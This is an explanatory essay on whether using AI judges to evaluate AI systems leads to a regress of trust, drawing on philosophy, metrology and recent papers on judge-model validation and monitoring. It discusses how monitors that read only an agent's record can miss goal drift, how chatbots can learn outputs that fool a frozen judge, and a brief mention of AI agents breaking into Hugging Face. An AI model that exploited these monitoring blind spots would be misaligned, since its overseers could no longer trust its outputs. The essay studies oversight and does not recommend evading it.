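# The regress of trust when AI systems are used to evaluate AI systems

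## The argument that evaluating AI with AI leads to a regress

An AI evaluator is an AI system that scores or audits the output or behaviour of another AI system. Developers use AI evaluators to rank chatbots, train new models and monitor AI systems in use. Investigators of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, also relied on AI analysts. An evaluator's results are useful only if it is reliable. A developer can check it with another AI evaluator, but that evaluator's reliability is then in doubt too. Each check seems to need a further check, which philosophers call a regress. The usual answer is that the series has to stop at human judgment.

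### Why AI systems grade other AI systems

People used to do this marking, and researchers still measure most AI evaluators against human judgment. But people are slow and expensive, and two of them often mark the same answer differently. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI evaluators, finds these limits most acute where evaluation has to run continuously, as it does during model training, or where a public leaderboard compares many models at once. The amount of material to check is also growing. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which its engineers then have to approve.

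A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can mark answers quickly and cheaply, and on many open-ended tasks its marks come close to human ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) traces the case for this practice to early work on chatbot evaluation, which found that models and human markers agreed about 80% of the time. The marks are now used to compile leaderboards and to choose which machine-written text goes into the next model's training data. They are also used as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each answer and shifts towards answers that score higher.

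A judge model is a language model that gives verdicts on text. Many automatic checks do not need one. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives the example of a drug dose, where a fixed rule can verify the arithmetic. But no fixed rule can decide whether a doctor's note captured what mattered in a visit, such as a medicine that the patient stopped taking because of side effects. A person or a model has to read the evidence and interpret it.

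To set up a judge model, the developer writes a prompt containing instructions, a rubric (the written criteria, often with a scale), the question the chatbot received and its answer. The judge model then generates text, typically a few lines of reasoning followed by a verdict. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes pointwise evaluation, in which the model scores one answer at a time, and pairwise evaluation, in which it picks the better of two answers to the same question. An ordinary program turns the verdicts into an average, a pass rate, or the share of comparisons that one chatbot won. So a precise-looking score of 87.4% comes from a language model generating text, the same way the chatbot produced its answers. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists several well-known biases of judge models, including favouring longer answers, sensitivity to the order of answers, and favouring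 the judge's own output.

### One chain, and the argument about where it ends

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a day, far more than its staff can read, so a judge model marks every answer pass or fail. To check whether the judge marks well, the bank adds a second model that reads each answer with the judge's verdict and decides whether the verdict was right. The same question then arises about the second model, so staff label 300 answers by hand, and the bank finds that the second model's decisions are consistent with those labels in, say, 270 cases, or 90%.

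If the second model reports that the judge is right on 95% of answers, the judge's real rate, by the staff's standard, could be as low as 85%, because all of the second model's mistakes might be approvals of wrong judgments. This range doesn't account for sampling error in the sample of 300. Nobody in the bank checks the labels, so they are the end point, meaning the part that a chain of validation relies on but does not validate.

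Real chains look much like this. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, used a Gemini model as the judge, with three votes per response. It compared the judge with models from other families and with human raters. The human raters scored 73 responses, all ones on which the judge's votes varied widely, so their ratings could reveal little about cases where the judge was confident but wrong. The audit acknowledges the risk of using a Gemini model to judge Gemini models, and treats the human ratings as a consistency check, not as independent ground truth.

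The argument that such chains must end with people runs as follows.

1. An AI evaluator's verdict deserves trust only if someone has validated the evaluator, that is, shown that its verdicts are right often enough for the use made of them.
2. Validation needs a standard other than the evaluator itself.
3. If that standard is another AI evaluator, someone has to validate that one too.
4. The chain of validation can neither run on for ever nor circle back on itself.
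5. Only human judgment can serve as the end point.

Therefore the chain ends in human judgment.

Premise 1 is close to official good practice. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of reporting guidelines for judge models, recommends that users validate the judge, commonly by measuring its correlation with human judgment, and state how often they will repeat the validation. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) accepts a judge model "as a measured instrument, not as an unexamined source of truth".

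Premise 2 has at least one apparent counterexample. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes SAGE, a test suite that uses no human labels, partly because human markers have biases too. SAGE checks whether a judge's preference between two answers stays the same when they swap places, and whether a judge that ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C. These tests can catch bad judges, but a judge that always picks the longer answer would pass both and still be useless. Showing that an evaluator's verdicts are right therefore still requires something outside the evaluator.

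*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) strongly defends premise 4's ban on circular justification. It argues that when one model's judgment justifies another's, the justification is circular by construction, and that neither a better model nor calibration can fix this. That seems right for a judge validated only by other judges, but it is less clear why it would hold for a judge calibrated against human labels, since those labels come from outside the circle.

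If premises 1 to 4 are true, the chain has a last member that nothing in the chain validates. If that member were an AI evaluator, then by premise 1 neither its verdicts nor any further up the chain would deserve trust. So either the chain ends in something that deserves trust on other grounds, or none of its verdicts deserve trust. These premises don't require the last member to be a person. It might be a proof checker (a small program that accepts or rejects formal mathematical proofs), the result of running a piece of code, or a convention that everyone agrees to adopt. Only premise 5 excludes these, so the argument depends most on that premise.

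Premise 5 also combines two claims, that human judgment is fit to be the end point and that nothing else is, and a person can hold either one without the other. Premise 1 contains a related restriction, since it requires validation only of *AI* evaluators. Without the word "AI", it would require validating the bank's staff as well. Chen and colleagues define an evaluator as any mechanism that maps a candidate piece of work to a signal of quality, and they list human raters alongside proof checkers and judge models. One decent reason to exempt human raters is that the chatbot exists to serve people, so their reaction settles some questions, such as whether an answer is rude. That reason is much weaker when the question is whether the answer stated the overdraft fee correctly, because staff can be wrong about the fee.

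"Human judgment" can also mean several things. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes reviewing an AI's proposed verdicts, labelling examples without seeing the AI's scores, and writing the criteria that the AI then applies. It favors the last, in which experts decide what information an answer must contain and the model only looks for it. All three would satisfy premise 5, but they require very different amounts of human work and leave room for different machine errors.

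### Older forms of the problem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), Sextus probably lived in the second or third century CE and belonged to the Pyrrhonian sceptics, who questioned whether belief is ever rational. His *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* reports five patterns of argument that lead to suspension of judgment. Three of them together trap anyone who offers a proof. Either the proof needs a further proof, which needs another, without end, or it relies on the claim in dispute, or it rests on an unproved assumption.

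Premise 4 rules out the endless series and the circle, so a defender of human judgment must answer the objection that its reliability is merely assumed. Citing evidence that people judge well does little to help, because somebody had to judge that evidence. Sextus advised suspending judgment, but the bank cannot do that, because leaving the chatbot running and switching it off are both decisions.

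The sociologist Harry Collins found a version of this regress in physics. In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that a large aluminium bar was registering gravitational waves, at about seven peaks a day, far more than cosmological theory allowed. Six other experiments found none. Weber criticised all six, and some of his own critics found fault with five of them. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's commentary on Collins's book *Changing Order*, quotes Collins's explanation that physicists could learn whether the waves were there only by building a good detector, but could recognise a good detector only by its getting the correct result, which depended on whether the waves were there. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. *The experimenters' regress* (Godin and Gingras, 2002) connects it with the older sceptical tradition.

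Weber's critics calibrated their detectors with electrostatic pulses and eventually persuaded him to do the same. By that measure, their instruments were at least as sensitive as his. Collins argues that this need not have ended the dispute. Calibration assumes that the substitute signal acts on the detector's bar as a gravitational wave would, and one researcher objected that a pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on all of it. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer by rejecting this calibration method.

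The bank's 300 labelled answers are a substitute signal in this sense. They are informative about future answers only to the extent that those answers resemble the labelled ones. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) makes this point about any fixed set of labelled outputs that developers use to monitor a judge. The result of such a check depends only on the judge and the old outputs, so it cannot show when a new version of the chatbot starts to produce answers that fool the judge.

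Collins concluded that scientists broke the regress by limiting how freely they interpreted results, not by calibration alone. Feiten counters that physicists' reliance on social cues, such as a laboratory's reputation, does not prove that scientific criteria were missing. The philosopher Alan Franklin also criticized the account, and Collins replied that he had never called Weber's critics irrational or replication impossible. By 1975, most physicists accepted that Weber was wrong. Regresses like this do end in practice, sometimes before anyone can explain why.

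Metrology, the science of measurement, has the most orderly solution to the regress. A shop checks its scale against test weights, a laboratory checks the test weights against better ones, and so on up to a national institute. JCGM's *2.41 metrological traceability*, an entry in the field's international vocabulary, calls a result traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference. Each calibration contributes to the uncertainty, as the second model's 10% error rate did in the bank's chain. For the units of the international system, the top of the chain is a definition, so it makes no sense to ask whether the kilogram has the right mass, and metrologists ask instead how closely a laboratory has realised it. A chain of AI evaluators has no comparable definition of a helpful answer at its top.

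According to the JCGM entry, a result that is traceable to a respectable end point may still contain mistakes or be too uncertain for its purpose. Possolo, Bruce and Watters explain in *Metrological Traceability* that, under the policy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, using an instrument the institute has calibrated does not by itself make a measurement traceable. Whoever reports the measurement has to describe the whole chain, and whoever uses it has to assess the claim. A developer who writes "validated against human judgment" without saying which people labelled which items and when would fall well short of this standard.

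### The problem stated for language models

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) were early to describe the regress for judge models. They write that judges, like the models they grade, "cannot be trusted", because small changes of wording can sway both. They add that many tools of the time left developers to take the judges' verdicts on faith. As a cautionary example, they cite a preprint which claimed that GPT-4 could ace MIT's exams in electrical engineering and computer science. Other researchers debunked it within hours, citing its reliance on GPT-4 to grade itself.

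Shankar and colleagues' remedy is a program called EvalGen. A language model suggests criteria, the developer edits them, and a model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as a prompt for a judge that returns true or false. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs thumbs up or thumbs down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks. Shankar and colleagues concede that full validation would mean labelling every output, which "defeats the purpose" of having a judge.

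Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen with 16 marked outputs on each of two tasks and compared it with SPADE, a fully automatic predecessor. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, though both sets also failed 39% of the good ones. The marks cannot explain EvalGen's gain, since it had marks for only 16 outputs and SPADE had them for all 100. They credit the gain to having people choose the criteria. But this did not raise the share of bad outputs caught when the task was to check information that a model had extracted from medical calls, where both programs caught only a third.

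Shankar and colleagues also watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, and what they saw is more troubling for premise 5. The participants needed criteria to mark outputs, but they discovered their criteria by marking. Two of them began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided after seeing more answers that *mostly* proper nouns would do. One of these two also admitted to giving bad marks to outputs they did not think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier marks. The researchers call the shifting of standards "criteria drift". Nine people working for at most 40 minutes each is thin evidence, and the criteria might have settled in a longer session. The researchers doubt it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them, and a system in use keeps producing new outputs. If they are right, the bank's staff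 may have applied one standard to the tenth answer and a different one to the two-hundredth.

Two years later, Chen and colleagues described the same problem in training, where a bad evaluator does more damage because the model learns from the evaluator's mistakes. They survey 1,250 papers on AI systems that help to improve themselves. In the simplest loop, a model produces answers, a signal scores them, and the model changes towards whatever scored well. They argue that every self-improvement loop uses a signal in place of human judgment, and that the loop's ceiling is "exactly the quality of that substitute".

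They rank formal proof checkers as the strongest signal, followed by feedback from running code, then judge models and other learned scorers, and last a model's own confidence in its answers. Self-improvement has worked best with the higher-ranked signals. They describe this as a qualitative pattern in the literature and not a measured law, so "exactly" overstates the evidence.

The survey's account of failures gives some empirical support to the ban on circles. When the model that answers and the model that scores share the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), their errors tend to coincide, and training then rewards the model's most confident mistakes. Chen and colleagues also report an experiment, the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside feedback. The amount of new information per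 round fell by 55%, and adding a single outside check in round three raised it again. The measure tracks change, not correctness, so the experiment shows stagnation more clearly than error. Researchers have started to use the same loops to improve evaluators, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether this stabilises the evaluators or compounds their biases. They add that no one has established the minimum outside grounding a loop needs.

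### Who disputes which premise

Li and colleagues accept the argument but qualify premise 5. They prove that a monitor which reads only a system's internal record cannot always certify that the system has kept to its goal, because two runs can leave identical records and still differ on that point. The monitor needs outside information, though not always from a person. For example, a literature search can settle whether a cited paper exists. On their account, the authority to set and revise the goal must stay with humans. Human judgment then ends the regress in roughly the way a definition does in metrology, by setting the standard, while machines can do much of the measuring.

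Developers who train models on AI feedback under a short list of written principles can also accept all five premises. They claim that a small amount of human input at the end point can support a very large amount of AI judgment above it. People who would end the chain with a proof checker accept premises 1 to 4 but deny premise 5, at least for tasks where someone can formally state what counts as correct.

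The proposal that AI evaluators check one another challenges premises 3 and 4. Its supporters say that mutual support between evaluators need not be viciously circular if they make different mistakes, much as independent witnesses can corroborate each other even if none is beyond doubt. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites a panel of smaller models from separate families whose verdicts correlated with human judgment better than a single large judge's did, at a seventh of the cost. But the evidence for the panel is its agreement with people, so this result still depends on human judgment.

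The most thorough rejection of premise 5 is in Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026). He starts from the principle that an evaluator can certify nothing finer than the distinctions it can draw, and that finding its limit would take a sharper evaluator with a limit of its own. Since evaluators are agents, "whether language models or humans", he concludes that the regress "has no privileged end point". The bank's 300 labels would then only mark where the bank stopped checking. In effect, Mahran keeps premise 1's demand for validation but deletes the word "AI" from it.

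## The view that no evaluator can be certified

Mahran uses a small mathematical model to argue that the regress has no privileged end point. The model describes an evaluator by the inputs it can tell apart. Two inputs belong to the same cell if the evaluator perceives them identically, and the cells form its partition. A sharper evaluator has a finer partition. The model's one axiom is that an agent's response to an input depends only on what it perceives of that input, so a verdict can't depend on a difference that the evaluator doesn't perceive. Suppose the bank's chatbot tells a customer that the overdraft fee is £25. An employee who marks this answer without opening the fee schedule sees the same thing whether the fee is still £25 or has risen to £35, so she must give the same mark in both cases.

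*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how this kind of blindness affects judge models. Each judge graded outputs with and without the material that the outputs were supposed to respect, such as a source article. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims labelled for whether a source supports them, the best judge without the material reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where guessing gets 0.5. The worst judge with the material reached 0.775, so no choice of judge made up for the missing text on this benchmark.

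### A floor but no ceiling

Suppose the evaluator tests another system, which Mahran calls the examinee, and the examinee separates every pair of inputs that the evaluator separates. Mahran proves that the examinee can then pass every test the evaluator can grade, provided each input has an acceptable reply. An evaluator can grade a test if any two inputs that look the same to it have the same acceptable replies. Each of the examinee's cells lies inside one of the evaluator's cells, so the examinee can work out which of the evaluator's cells an input belongs to and give the same acceptable reply to every input in that cell. The proof shows that a winning set of replies exists, but the model doesn't address whether the examinee can compute it.

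In the opposite case, two inputs look identical to the examinee but different to the evaluator. The examinee must give both the same answer, so it fails on at least one if no answer is acceptable for both.

A pass therefore shows that the examinee can draw at least the distinctions its evaluator draws, but not how many more it can draw. This is a one-sided bound, and harder questions don't raise it because they don't change which distinctions the evaluator can perceive.

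Mahran's worked example has twenty solutions, one for each combination of valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The judge reads only the final answer, so it can't distinguish a valid solution from the flawed one with the same answer. No rubric confined to the final answer can change this, however long it is. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the judge sends the examinee a solution and accepts any reply it can't tell from the one it sent. Mahran proves that no test the judge can grade establishes more about the examinee's ability to tell solutions apart.

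Suppose the judge sends the flawed solution ending in 7. An examinee that reads both the reasoning and the answer can send back the valid solution ending in 7, and so can one that reads only the answer. The judge registers a 7 from each and passes both. The same happens for all twenty solutions, so the judge cannot tell which examinee can follow the reasoning. The judge does catch an examinee that misreads 8 as 3, because that examinee has to send the same reply to solutions ending in either digit, but it cannot tell from this failure whether the examinee reads the reasoning.

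Mahran then adds a judge that reads only the reasoning. On its own, this judge has just two cells and can't tell an answer of 3 from an answer of 8. Together, the two judges separate all twenty solutions, since any two solutions differ in the answer, the reasoning or both. An examinee that keeps sending back valid solutions now fails on all ten flawed ones. An examinee that reads and uses the reasoning can pass on all twenty, which establishes an ability that the answer-only judge could not detect. The two judges still can't show why an examinee failed, because one that reads the reasoning but conceals this fails on the same ten solutions as one that doesn't read it.

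In general, adding an evaluator improves discrimination only if it separates some pair of inputs that no existing evaluator separates. Three votes from one judge, as in the Gemini audit, add no distinctions, though averaging them may cancel some random error, which this rule does not cover. Several different judges may also add few distinctions if their errors overlap.

### Why the regress has no ground

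The evaluator has its own partition, and checking whether that partition is fine enough starts the series of ever sharper evaluators that Mahran describes. With a finite set of inputs, this series must stop, because each sharper evaluator splits at least one cell. Above the answer-only judge, there can be at most ten more evaluators before every solution has its own cell. Mahran accepts this, and objects instead that the series is ungrounded. Nothing in the theory places an actual agent at the top, and the claim that some agent is there would have to come from an agent lower down.

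An agent lower down can't easily check such a claim. It can rule out a supervisor that makes coarser distinctions than it does. It can learn that a supervisor makes finer ones only if the supervisor responds differently to two inputs that look identical to the agent, and even then it does not learn that the supervisor is *right* about them. Introspection doesn't help, because the agent will report the same thing about both inputs. The agent may still respond differently when it sees the two inputs side by side, because the pair counts as a third input. For example, an employee who passes two answers on different days might notice the difference when she compares them.

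Mahran denies premise 5 because the bank's staff have partitions too, and nobody has established that those are fine enough. He accepts that there are facts about which answers are right, but he argues that some agent with limited perception always has to establish them, and that any standard supposed to stand above all agents would in practice be some agent's partition. This applies even to the overdraft fee, which is whatever the bank has decided it is, because somebody still has to read the schedule correctly.

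### How much the theory proves

In the model, two inputs are either identical to an agent or fully distinct, and the same input always gets the same reply. Real language models often choose their words partly at random, and Mahran shows how much this weakens the result. A system that can't tell a 3 from an 8 might get both right by luck, but the chance is at most one in four. If the evaluator asks about each digit five times, the chance of getting every answer right falls below one in a thousand. Mahran leaves open what happens when an agent can partly distinguish two inputs, which could matter a good deal. A single verdict from a judge that favours the correct answer only 55% of the time is little better than a guess, but if its errors are independent, a few hundred verdicts on the same question will usually show which answer is correct.

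The floor also depends on the evaluator testing every input its claims cover, and no bank can do that for all the questions its customers might ask.

The gap between discrimination and competence is a bigger problem for the regress. Mahran counts any way an input can affect a reply as perception, including copying. A program that returns its prompt word for word therefore has the finest possible partition and passes the echo test while understanding nothing. He acknowledges this, but I think it matters more for his regress than he allows.

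Most language models can copy a short prompt. By the theory's definition, a judge model that can do this is already as sharp as possible about the text in its prompt, so the regress has no sharper evaluator to move up to. The limit on perception still applies to a judge that never receives some of the material, such as one that gets the answer without the reasoning. For the material a judge does receive, the open question is whether it uses the distinctions available to it to reach the right verdict. The five premises produce a regress about that question, but the partition theorems don't.

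The one-sided bound is also less discouraging for the bank than for someone who wants to show that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, which requires an upper limit on what the model can do. Tests can establish a lower limit, which is what the bank needs to show that its judge can tell a correct answer from a misleading one. Staff can send the judge pairs of answers that differ in a way they recognise and see whether its verdicts differ accordingly, but they can't show that the judge catches errors they would miss.

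How high the floor has to be depends on the use. If the bank only wants final answers checked, the answer-only judge is good enough. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes the similar point that a judge model insensitive to some kind of change in a text may be adequate when the evaluation isn't about that change.

Premise 1 requires only validation, which is weaker than certification in Mahran's sense. The sceptical conclusion that no evaluator deserves trust follows only if people have no good reason to trust what they cannot certify.

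### Trust without certification

Reliabilist philosophers deny that step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the best-known version of their view to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman. On his account, a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. The share should be well above half but need not be 100%. Beliefs reached by reasoning get their justification from earlier beliefs, and the chain ends in processes such as perception, which don't take other beliefs as input. Those processes have to be reliable, but nobody needs to have shown that they are.

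The philosopher William Alston, in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, used this idea against an argument modelled on Sextus. The sceptic claims that a belief is justified only if it satisfies some valid principle, so the believer must also be justified in thinking there is such a principle, and so on without end. Alston replies that the principle only has to exist and apply to the belief. The believer needs further grounds only to justify the separate claim that the belief is justified, so "the regress never gets started." He compares justification to nourishment, which depends on what a meal is made of, not on whether the eater knows it isn't cardboard.

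This exemption is of limited help to the bank. Alston concedes that a person who accepts somebody else's claim does need grounds for thinking that the claimant is justified. The bank is in that position towards both its judge model and its staff, so the exemption covers a person's own judgment but not human judgment in general. Alston is more lenient elsewhere in the paper, where he suggests that a reader who unthinkingly, and correctly, assumes that the local newspaper is reliable can still learn the news from it.

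Laurence BonJour's well-known objection to reliabilism shows why the bank shouldn't settle for the newspaper reader's position. BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power. Norman comes to believe through clairvoyance that the President is in New York. Most people feel that he isn't justified, although his process is reliable. If the bank relied on an untested judge model that happened to be excellent, it would be in much the same position.

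So the bank needs grounds, and the sceptic will say that any grounds are circular. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers this charge against the senses. To check whether someone saw a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, an investigator can look for himself, consult a photograph, or have an instrument read the photograph, but at some point somebody has to use their senses. Any track record for perception therefore relies on perception. Alston argues that such a record can still justify trust. The investigator is justified in each observation as long as it rests on his experience in the normal way and he has no strong reason to doubt it. He doesn't first need to establish that his senses are reliable, so his observations can support that conclusion. The argument can't persuade someone who truly doubts the senses, since that person won't accept the observations.

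*Alston's "Epistemic Level Confusion" and Disguised Fideism* objects that rationalists who follow Alston become fideists, people who rest their beliefs on faith. The objection has some force, but if justification were required at every level, nobody would be justified in believing anything.

The harder objection is that Alston's reasoning may justify too much. In Jonathan Vogel's example, Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. She reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable without ever having checked the tank. A judge model used to confirm its own verdicts would build up the same perfect record. One proposed remedy rules out investigations that could never have counted against the hypothesis. This excludes Roxanne's investigation but allows the bank's comparison with its staff's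 labels, which could have gone badly. The model and the staff did disagree in 30 of the 300 cases.

Reliabilists also have to say which process they are rating. Someone who sees a maple tree on a sunny afternoon is using vision, but also the narrower process of seeing a maple tree in good light, and the two may differ in reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It matters in practice for the bank, because a judge that is right on 95% of all answers might be right on a much smaller share of answers about fees.

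Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies reliabilism to machine learning. He holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, and that people judge its reliability by three kinds of indicators: its technical performance, sound scientific practice in building and using it, and acceptance by a competent community. He compares such algorithms to the microscope, which scientists trust without a higher authority certifying it. They trust it because of the laws of optics used to build it, the knowledge of the person looking through it, and a community able to reject a bad observation.

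Durán doesn't think high accuracy is enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gets 0.5. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán argues that they had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal from their facial traits. The bank's 90% has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It shows that a model can reproduce the staff's marks, but not that those marks measure what the bank cares about.

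Reliabilism holds human and machine evaluators to the same standard. A proof checker or a well-tested judge model can qualify as reliable, and a person may fail to, for example when tired. But two of Durán's three kinds of reliability indicator depend on competent people, so in his version human judgment is still part of the reason to trust a machine, even where the regress does not end with a person.

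## The view that the chain must end in human judgment

Li and colleagues start from nearly the same fact as Mahran, that a verdict can't depend on anything that never reaches the evaluator, but they treat it as a design problem. For any check on an AI system, they ask what information the verdict needs, who should check and how often, and who may change the goal. They call human judgment ineliminable because of their answer to the last question.

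In this model, a principal (the person or institution with the right to set the goal) sets the standard for success. The system works in steps, such as one cycle of a coding agent editing a program, testing it and trying again. Its internal record contains every input, state, output and log that it can read. The goal has drifted if the system's actual goal differs from the principal's standard. A monitor certifies a set of runs only if it is right about every one of them.

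### What the record cannot settle

Li and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns two runs with identical records, only one of which kept to the goal. A monitor that reads only the record receives the same input both times, so it gives the same answer, and one of those answers is wrong. Adding a second monitor of the same record, or taking a vote among a hundred of them, doesn't help. Neither does using more capable monitors, because the proof doesn't depend on how a monitor works.

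Their example is a bibliography reference, which can look the same whether the cited paper exists or a language model invented it, so the only way to tell is to search the literature.

Invented citations are becoming more common. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit that Maxim Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Human reviewers miss these citations too. *CheckIfExist* (2026) cites an analysis of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, which found more than 100 invented citations in at least 53 papers, although three or more reviewers had passed each paper. The reviewers could have looked the references up, but a person who doesn't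 do so is in no better position to catch an invented citation than a program that has no way to check.

Proposition 1 applies only where such a pair of runs can occur, and Li and colleagues leave it to each deployer to establish that one can. Sometimes the record contains everything needed for the verdict. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) included a task with five requirements that anyone could check in the output itself, among them an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. On another task, a judge model that read only the transcript had done worse than an outside check. The gap narrowed on this task, as the study had predicted. The agent's verdict on its own work was still useless, because the agent accepted its own claims without checking them.

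Proposition 1 also rules out only monitors that are right every time, whereas premise 1 of the regress argument requires verdicts that are right often enough. So the proposition alone can't show that a monitor of the record is too weak for a given use. A high share of correct verdicts can't show that the monitor is good enough either. A monitor that approved every biomedical paper unread would have been right about fabricated references in 99.6% of the early-2026 papers, but would have caught none of the fabrications.

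### How far apart the checks can be

Li and colleagues prove that no general method can determine in advance whether any given AI system will keep its goals indefinitely. They imagine a system that simulates another program and switches to a new goal if that program ever halts. A method that could always predict whether such systems would keep their goals could also predict whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. The theorem matters little in practice for the bank's chatbot, because simulation can settle the question for any fixed number of steps. The theorem also does not establish that a human could do what no algorithm can, which Li and colleagues concede "requires a separate argument".

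The stronger reason to check during a run is that errors accumulate. Suppose each step comes out right with probability at least p, given that all the steps before it were right. Then a segment of L steps is free of error with probability at least p^L. The designer chooses a target t and looks for the longest segment that satisfies p^L ≥ t. Taking logarithms gives L ln p ≥ ln t, and because ln p is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

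L ≤ ln t / ln p

The longest safe segment is this ratio, rounded down to a whole number. With p = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the ratio is about 13.5, so the checkpoints can be 13 steps apart. Raising p to 0.99 increases the spacing to 68 steps, while keeping p at 0.95 and raising t to 0.9 reduces it to 2. As p approaches 1, the spacing grows without limit, so more reliable systems need fewer checks. A target of 0.5 is loose because it allows an error in almost half the segments, which must then be repaired at the checkpoint.

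Li and colleagues then bound the risk over a task of 100 steps, which needs eight checkpoints at this spacing, including one at the end. They assume that a checkpoint finds and repairs a faulty segment with probability at least q = 0.99. Each segment is correct before its checkpoint with probability at least 0.95^13, or about 0.513. After the checkpoint, that rises to at least 0.513 + 0.487 × 0.99, or about 0.9951. All eight segments are correct after their checkpoints with probability at least 0.9617, so the risk that any of them is still faulty is at most 3.83%.

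This bound assumes that the run starts in a correct state and that the checkpoints never spoil correct work. The steps need not be independent, but p and q must hold whatever the earlier history, as long as the earlier checkpoints succeeded. The values are illustrative, and according to the paper, only tests in each deployment can validate them.

A single check at the end of the 100 steps gives a smaller upper bound, 0.994%, but this does not mean that one check is safer than eight. The 3.83% includes failures that a later checkpoint repairs, and two upper bounds can't show which schedule does better. The comparison does show how heavily the model relies on q. After 100 unchecked steps at p = 0.95, the work is guaranteed only a 0.6% chance of being error-free, yet the calculation still assumes that the final check repairs it 99% of the time. The paper leaves open whether intermediate checks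 are worth the resources they use.

### Information and authority

None of these results mentions people. Proposition 1 requires information from outside the record but places no condition on who or what supplies it. Li and colleagues say it could come from a sensor, a database or an authenticated list of which server is which. In the *Lancet* audit, for example, Topaz's team checked 97.1 million references against PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar and found 4,046 fakes, about one in 24,000, according to ThePrint. An AI system separated fabrications from formatting errors. No group of human readers could have done this by reading the papers.

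The checker needn't be a language model either. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a small program that tests only whether a statement follows from a text found 92.7% of the errors in answers written from a source, when it had that source. A language-model judge with the same source found 91.5% and raised more false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase their source, the small program did barely better than guessing.

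So the claim about information supports premise 2, which requires a standard outside the evaluator, and if anything it weakens premise 5. People may still be the best available source in some cases. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that even before language models were widely used, some references matched nothing in the databases because of odd formatting or gaps in the indexes. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), people therefore searched for every suspect reference before calling it invented. But their role depends on what they can find, and a better index could replace them.

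Li and colleagues make a separate argument for the human role, based on authority. They argue that only people or institutions may set and revise an AI system's purpose, because institutions grant that right under their own rules, and being good at a task isn't enough to confer it. They cite Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a tribunal rejected the argument. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that even if an AI could verify its own output perfectly, it would still be unsettled who accepts responsibility for using it.

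Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make a similar distinction but start from a definition of control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They separate the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it. The system senses its surroundings, decides and acts, and AI can do any of these.

The claim about authority does support premise 5, but partly because Li and colleagues confine it to AI systems that serve human purposes. If a system exists to serve people's purposes, those purposes are the standard almost by definition. They also leave it to society to decide whether the principal's standard is legitimate. Someone who thinks that an AI could have a say of its own would reject the restriction, and would find no reason in the formal results to accept it.

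Within the restriction, the question is how much of the marking depends on authority. The search for invented citations depends on it only in part. Whether a database holds a paper with a certain title is a matter of fact. But some references resemble a real paper without matching it, and *HalluCitation Matters* counts one of these as invented if at least two key details, such as the title and the authors, are wrong. Someone had to choose that rule, and a different choice would have changed the count.

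The bank's 300 labels are a similar mixture. Some concern facts that staff can get wrong, such as the overdraft fee. But an employee who fails an answer for being too curt with a worried customer is helping to decide what the bank means by "curt". If the bank has given her that job, her verdict is part of the standard, and premise 5 holds. Her label doesn't have that authority just because a person made it. Without the bank's authorization, she is only guessing at its standard, and a judge model might guess better.

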